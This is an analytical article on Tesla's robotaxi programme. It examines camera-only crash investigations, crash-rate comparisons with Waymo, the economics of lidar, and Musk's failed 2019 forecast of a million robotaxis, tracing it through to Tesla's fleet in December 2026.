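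Tesla started work on better detection of poor visibility in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said in April 2025 that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminated the problem of glare, but the regulator did not know which cars had it.

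NHTSA (2026) has since moved to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. In a letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked for everything related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The document is not public.

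The nine crashes show the failure that critics of camera-only driving had predicted, in which the system continues without recognising that its images are inadequate. A robotaxi, unlike a customer's car using FSD, has no driver to warn when this happens. Nine crashes are few for a fleet of this size, although the regulator suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting. They do not establish a crash rate or prove that lidar would have prevented any particular crash.

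### Crash rates for Waymo and Tesla

Waymo has a strong safety record over a large number of miles. The company reports 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles through June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. It counts only miles its cars drove without a human driver, and adjusts the human figure for unreported crashes and for where in each city its cars drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a similar result in an independent study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes serious enough that a person would normally call the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than humans.

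Tesla's rate is much harder to establish because companies must report crashes but not mileage. Fortune (2026) estimated how far Tesla's robotaxis had driven in Austin by mid-January, when they still carried safety monitors (employees who could stop the car). The best available figure for the driverless cars that followed comes from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla. The table includes human rates where the source measured them in the same way. The human rates for the IIHS study come from TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

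| Source | Cars | Crashes counted | Miles | Rate per million miles | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Waymo, driverless | Any reported injury | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| IIHS | Waymo, driverless | 64 serious enough for a police report | About 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Fortune | Tesla, with monitors | 14 of any severity | About 0.8 million | 17.5 | None |
| Motorhead | Tesla, driverless | 24 of any severity | Nearly 2 million | About 12 | None |

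Tesla's crash total includes very minor events, so dividing 12 by 1.28 doesn't show that its cars crash nine times as often as Waymo's. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) lists a pothole hit at 5 mph and contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph among the reports on the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. The same problem affects Fortune's comparison of Tesla's 14 crashes with a human average of one per 500,000 miles, which put Tesla at eight times the human rate.

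IIHS judged 22% of the reports it examined serious enough to report to the police. If that share applied to Tesla's 24 driverless crashes, about five would count, or 2.6 per million miles, below the human rate of 4.06. If all 24 counted, the rate would be three times the human one. The true share is probably between 22% and 100%, because the regulator stopped requiring reports of some minor incidents in 2025. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether Tesla's driverless cars crash more or less often than people do. Even the lower rate is twice Waymo's, but five crashes are too few to make that difference reliable.

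The mileage is uncertain too. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" incident. For the blog's total to be right, the fleet must have driven about 1.6 million more by the end of September. If it drove less, its crash rate was higher. Some crashes also had nothing to do with the car's perception. Motorhead counts five, with and without monitors, in which a remote employee was driving. In one of these, described in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence.

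Even a fair comparison of the two companies would not isolate the effect of lidar, because Waymo also uses radar and detailed maps. Musk rejected such maps in 2019, saying they make a system brittle. Quartz (2026) also notes that Waymo's data is limited because its cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads. Tesla has shown that cars can carry passengers on some streets without a driver or lidar, but not that cameras alone can match Waymo's safety.

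### The price of lidar and the companies that kept it

Musk had a good case on cost in 2019. The sensors and computers on a Waymo could cost more than $100,000, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car, according to Miller. No company could have put Waymo's equipment into a mass-market sedan, and Tesla needed mass-market sales to build its fleet of data-collecting cars.

The cost argument against lidar was weaker for taxis, even then. Musk told the same audience that Tesla was designing its cars to last a million miles. Over that distance, an extra $98,000 comes to about ten cents a mile, which is a real disadvantage but not necessarily a prohibitive one. Lidar has also become far cheaper. In November 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced a model for ordinary cars at under $200, so price alone no longer rules lidar out of a family car. A robotaxi's full set costs much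 more because it needs several sensors, some with longer range.

The prediction that companies relying on lidar were doomed has been wrong about Waymo, which still uses lidar and runs a much larger driverless service than Tesla. Other companies that used lidar did close. Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors ended Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. Ford cited the long wait for a profitable business, General Motors cited the time and money needed to expand in a competitive market, and neither blamed lidar.

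## The forecast of a million robotaxis: timetable, arithmetic, reaction and outcome

Musk's forecast of more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 failed. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in each car, and in early December 2026 it had a little over 1,300 robotaxis. Musk had based the forecast on a schedule for the software, a count of cars and a calculation of what each car could earn.

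### Three steps and two different millions

According to New Atlas, Musk told the investors that self-driving would arrive in three steps:

1. The software would be "feature complete" in 2019. Musk uses this term for software that attempts every driving task but may still need a human to intervene.
2. By about the second quarter of 2020, Tesla would be confident enough to say that the person in the car need not pay attention.
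3. Towards the end of 2020, regulators in at least some jurisdictions would agree.

Musk allowed about half a year between the first step and the second, although Karpathy had just told the same audience that the last few nines of reliability would be the hardest. The third step was less of an obstacle than it sounded. Experts told the Associated Press that no federal law required advance approval for a car that met existing safety standards, and that most states were less strict than California. Tesla mainly lacked software it was willing to run without a driver.

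Musk also made two predictions about a million cars. The first was about equipment. He said that in a year's time Tesla would have "over a million cars with the full self-driving computer, hardware, everything". The second was about a working service, and InsideHook's *Analyst* (2020) quotes it as "next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road". He connected the two by saying that an over-the-air update would turn every car with the computer into a robotaxi once the software was ready.

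Under Musk's own timetable, Tesla could not have had a million robotaxis operating in 2020. If only some jurisdictions gave approval, and only near the end of the year, Teslas everywhere else would have to wait. Owners would also have to agree to lend their cars.

### When a million cars had the computer

Musk expected 500,000 cars with eight cameras by the end of June 2019, but many of them had older computers. Tesla planned to deliver 360,000 to 400,000 cars in 2019, according to Fortune (2019), and had already delivered 63,000 by the end of March. That left at most 337,000 for the rest of the year. To have a million cars built with the new computer by mid-2020, Tesla would have needed to deliver another 663,000 in six months. Tesla could have reached Musk's number only if it also replaced the computers in its older cars.

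The table adds up the deliveries that Tesla later published. The last column starts from Musk's 500,000.

| End of | Delivered since April 2019 | All cars with eight cameras |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | 305,000 | 709,000 |
| June 2020 | 484,000 | 889,000 |
| September 2020 | 624,000 | 1,028,000 |
| December 2020 | 804,000 | 1,209,000 |
| March 2021 | 989,000 | 1,394,000 |
| June 2021 | 1,190,000 | 1,595,000 |

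The millionth car with the computer therefore left Tesla around the end of March 2021, about a year late. The date is approximate because Tesla also fitted the computer to some older cars, and because some Model 3s delivered in early April 2019 still had the old one. The pandemic slowed production in 2020, but even before it Tesla had not planned to build enough new cars to reach a million on time. The statement about equipment eventually came true, but the cars did not become robotaxis, and Musk has since conceded that this computer cannot drive unsupervised.

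### What a robotaxi was supposed to earn

Musk described the proposed Tesla Network as a combination of Uber and Airbnb. Owners would use an app to add or withdraw their cars, and Tesla would keep 25% to 30% of the revenue. Where too few owners took part, Tesla would supply its own cars. It had already stopped letting customers buy their Model 3s at the end of a lease because it wanted those cars for the network, according to Transport Topics' *CEO Elon Musk Makes Self-Driving Technology Tesla’s Costly New Calling* (2019).

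Musk based his economic argument on the time cars sit idle. He said a typical car is used for 10 to 12 hours a week and an autonomous one might be used for 55 to 60, making it about five times as useful. He was still making this argument in January 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that use would rise from 10 hours a week to 50 or 55 and that cars could deliver packages while people slept.

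Tesla then put a price on the extra hours. Sonnad (2020), in *The Economics Of A Tesla Robotaxi*, lists the main assumptions: a fare of about $1 a mile, a running cost of $0.18 a mile, 90,000 miles a year, and a gross profit of about $30,000 per car. If a robotaxi had a passenger for all 90,000 miles, it would earn far more than that, so the estimate must allow for empty miles. The other numbers show how many:

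profit = total miles × (share of miles with a passenger × fare − running cost)

$30,000 = 90,000 × (share × $1 − $0.18)

Tesla assumed the car would drive about half its miles (51%) empty. This was cautious, since estimates at the time ranged from 15% for a well-managed fleet to 38% for New York taxis and about half for Uber drivers.

The $30,000 was for the owner and Tesla combined. Reisinger calculated the owner's share as 70% of that, or $21,000. But Musk had said that Tesla would take its share from revenue, before costs. If Tesla takes 30% of the fares and the owner pays to run the car, the owner keeps about $15,000. The next table is based on that assumption, with one other number changed at a time.

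| Change | Fares | Running cost | Combined profit | Owner's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with half the miles empty | $45,000 | $16,200 | $28,800 | $15,300 |
| 60% of miles empty | $36,000 | $16,200 | $19,800 | $9,000 |
| 50,000 miles a year | $25,000 | $9,000 | $16,000 | $8,500 |
| Running cost of $0.36 a mile | $45,000 | $32,400 | $12,600 | −$900 |
| Fare of $0.50 a mile | $22,500 | $16,200 | $6,300 | −$450 |

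At a fare of 50 cents a mile, the owner loses money while Tesla still collects $6,750 a year. A fare of $1 looked safe in 2019, when Uber and Lyft charged $2 to $3, but it would have been harder to sustain with a million robotaxis competing for passengers and offering 45 billion paid miles a year.

Sonnad, who had co-founded a company that carried passengers in Teslas, thought 18 cents a mile optimistically low. He also doubted that a Model 3 built in 2020 would still be working as a taxi in 2030. Musk's figures give some support to that doubt. In remarks recorded by CleanTechnica, he put the cost of a Model 3 robotaxi at under $38,000 and said Tesla had designed the car to last a million miles, but its current battery to last only 300,000 to 500,000. Spread over a million miles, the car costs about 4 cents a mile. If it lasts only 300,000 miles, it costs nearly 13 cents a mile, which leaves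 about 5 of the 18 cents for electricity, tyres, cleaning and repairs.

The annual mileage is doubtful too. A car used 60 hours a week must average 29 mph, including stops, to cover 90,000 miles a year, yet Musk expected most of the business to be in cities. If the owner needs the car for 12 of those hours and it averages 20 mph for the other 48, it covers about 50,000 miles a year for hire.

When asked about some of the figures at the event, Musk replied, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there." The journalist Nick Bunkley reported the remark, and The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019) reproduces it. It is unclear which numbers Musk meant. He nevertheless relied on the calculation when he told consumers that buying any other car was "financially insane." If he had been right, it would have been odd for Tesla to sell many cars, because a car that cost $38,000 to make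 would have paid for itself in about 15 months.

### What analysts and engineers said in 2019

ARK Invest, a fund manager that held Tesla shares, gave the warmest response. Its analysts found the running cost and the fare in line with their own model for 2023. They thought Tesla could charge more than $1 before 2023 if it reached the market first. They also thought that data from nearly 400,000 cars put it years ahead of companies with a few hundred cars. On their test drive the car wobbled twice, once near cones around a service truck, but the engineer never had to take the wheel.

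Other favourable analysts made their praise conditional. Benzinga's *Wall Street Weighs In On Tesla's Autonomy Day Presentation* (2019) quotes William Stein of SunTrust, who thought the service could be financially compelling for owners and riders if Tesla achieved its goals. Jed Dorsheimer of Canaccord Genuity expected Tesla to gain market share if it came "remotely close" to its timetable. Gene Munster of Loup Ventures calculated that Musk's comments implied more than $300 billion in gross profit within ten years, but advised against taking them at face value.

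Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley was a more telling sceptic because he attributed nearly a third of Tesla's value to its future transport service. He still expected removing the safety driver on a large scale to take many years, "if not decades", according to GuruFocus' *Elon Musk Fails to Convince at Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019), whose author was betting against Tesla shares. On Jonas's test drive, the driver had to intervene when the car was about to miss a turn.

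Jeffrey Osborne of Cowen called the robotaxi plan "half-baked", Teslarati reported. He objected that Tesla, until then a maker of electric cars, now proposed to beat Nvidia in hardware, Google in software and the ride-hailing companies at their own business. Osborne had taken more impressive test rides at the Consumer Electronics Show, Dey reported in *Tesla Analysts Are Skeptical of Bold Autonomy Plans Ahead of Results*. Craig Irwin of Roth Capital suspected that Tesla wanted to distract investors from weak results.

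Engineers and industry researchers were blunter. Raj Rajkumar of Carnegie Mellon University called the plan a "pipe dream" and predicted that people would die, because "in the real world, crazy things happen". Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor, said he would eat the million robotaxis if they appeared in 2020. Mike Ramsey of the research firm Gartner told Design News (2019) that a million robotaxis would require very high sales plus every car Tesla had ever made, including early ones with nothing close to the necessary equipment. He also thought the cars had too few backup systems. The software engineer Grady Booch, quoted by The Next Web (2019), asked what would happen in rain or with mud on a camera lens.

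Tesla's share price changed little after investors heard the plan. On Tuesday 23 April, the first full trading day afterwards, it fell by as much as 2.7% before recovering most of the loss. In November 2020, before Tesla had any robotaxis, its market value passed the $500 billion that Musk had tied to autonomy during the share sale of May 2019.

### Missed dates, 2020 to 2024

In April 2020 Musk said that robotaxis were still on course for that year and that regulatory approval was the main uncertainty. The longest deadline in his original forecast, a year and three months, expired in July. By then Tasha Keeney of ARK was proposing that Tesla launch a less futuristic ride-hailing service in the meantime.

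In October 2020 Tesla released FSD Beta, which attempted city streets as well as motorways, to a small group of customers. The driver still had to supervise, but this was the closest Tesla had come to Musk's first step, about ten months after his deadline. Tesla opened the software to all North American buyers of FSD in November 2022. In January 2021 Musk predicted that the cars would drive more reliably than a human within the year. He made similar predictions in 2022 and 2023, each time for the end of the same year.

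In February 2023 investors sued Tesla and Musk for securities fraud, alleging that they had misled the market about when the cars would drive themselves. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in September 2024, accepting Tesla's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", a legal term for optimism too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the investors could try again.

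A million robotaxis by a stated year is a specific forecast in the everyday sense, but American securities law also gives companies considerable protection for forecasts if they warn investors of the risks. The dismissal does not show that Musk's forecasts were reasonable or that he believed them. The car buyers' case has a different basis, because it concerns Tesla's claim that cars already on sale had the necessary hardware.

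### From a dozen cars in Austin to driverless service

On 22 April 2025, exactly six years after the investor event, Musk said that Tesla would start selling rides in Austin that June with 10 to 20 cars. He gave few details (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says first Tesla robotaxis in Austin will be a fleet*). The service opened on schedule on 22 June with 10 to 12 Model Y compact SUVs, and invited passengers paid a flat fee of $4.20 (Condon, 2025, *Elon Musk launches Tesla robotaxi service in Austin with $4.20 flat fee*). A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat.

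Tesla (2025) listed the launch in its second-quarter report alongside its first delivery of a car that drove itself to its buyer. That car covered about 15 miles from the factory with nobody inside. Tesla then returned it to the supervised version of FSD, so the owner could not repeat the driverless trip.

In 2019 Musk promised robotaxis "with no one in them". Tesla began offering rides without monitors in a few of its Austin cars in January 2026, about five years after the end of 2020. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) records the start of unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. The whole Austin fleet did not appear to be running unsupervised until August, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*. On 3 September Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering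 wheel or pedals, in Austin. Musk had said in 2019 that such a car was probably two years away.

In November Tesla added Fort Worth and San Antonio, which brought the number of metropolitan areas with unsupervised service to eight. In January Musk had expected "dozens of major cities" by the end of the year. All eight areas are in Texas and Florida, where companies face fewer restrictions than in most states. Tesla serves only a small part of the city in most of these areas. In the San Francisco Bay Area every car still has a safety driver.

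### The fleet in December 2026, compared with Waymo's

Tesla had more than 1,300 robotaxis in early December, according to a Robotaxi Tracker count that Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. The website combines public records with reports from users. The Texas register alone listed 1,958 on 4 December, including 1,224 Cybercabs, but it covers every car that Tesla may operate without a driver, even those not yet carrying passengers. Even the larger number is about 0.2% of a million, but it has grown quickly, from about 420 at the start of September. In November, Tesla overtook Waymo on the Texas register for the first time.

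On 2 December Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. It did not say whether this included supervised miles or testing before the service opened. In October its unsupervised total was about 3.3 million. To reach 10 million without supervised miles, 1,300 cars would each have had to drive about 120 miles a day for the following six weeks. A busy taxi could drive that far, but Tesla had fewer than 1,300 cars for much of that time.

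Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, about 27 times Tesla's total even if all of Tesla's miles are counted. In October it reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, and it serves 15 major American cities. Kothari points out that Tesla's early growth has been faster. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads, while Tesla announced the same total about 17 months after opening in Austin. Waymo began when the technology was far less developed, so the comparison is better evidence of how quickly a company can expand now than of which company has the better system.

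### Owners' cars and the new target

Tesla's customers still cannot add their cars to the service, although in 2019 Musk expected those cars to make up most of the fleet. In July 2025 he said "confidently" that they would be able to in 2026, and Tesla now promises it for 2027.

Owners first need software that can drive their cars unsupervised. Tesla expects to deliver it in mid-2027, according to *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026). Tesla also hopes to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, and Dow asks what a buyer would do with a car that has no steering wheel before that software arrives. Musk has said that Tesla itself will own most Cybercabs, which makes the service closer to Waymo's than to the combination of Uber and Airbnb he described in 2019.

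In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package for Musk worth up to $1 trillion. One of its targets is to have a million robotaxis in operation.
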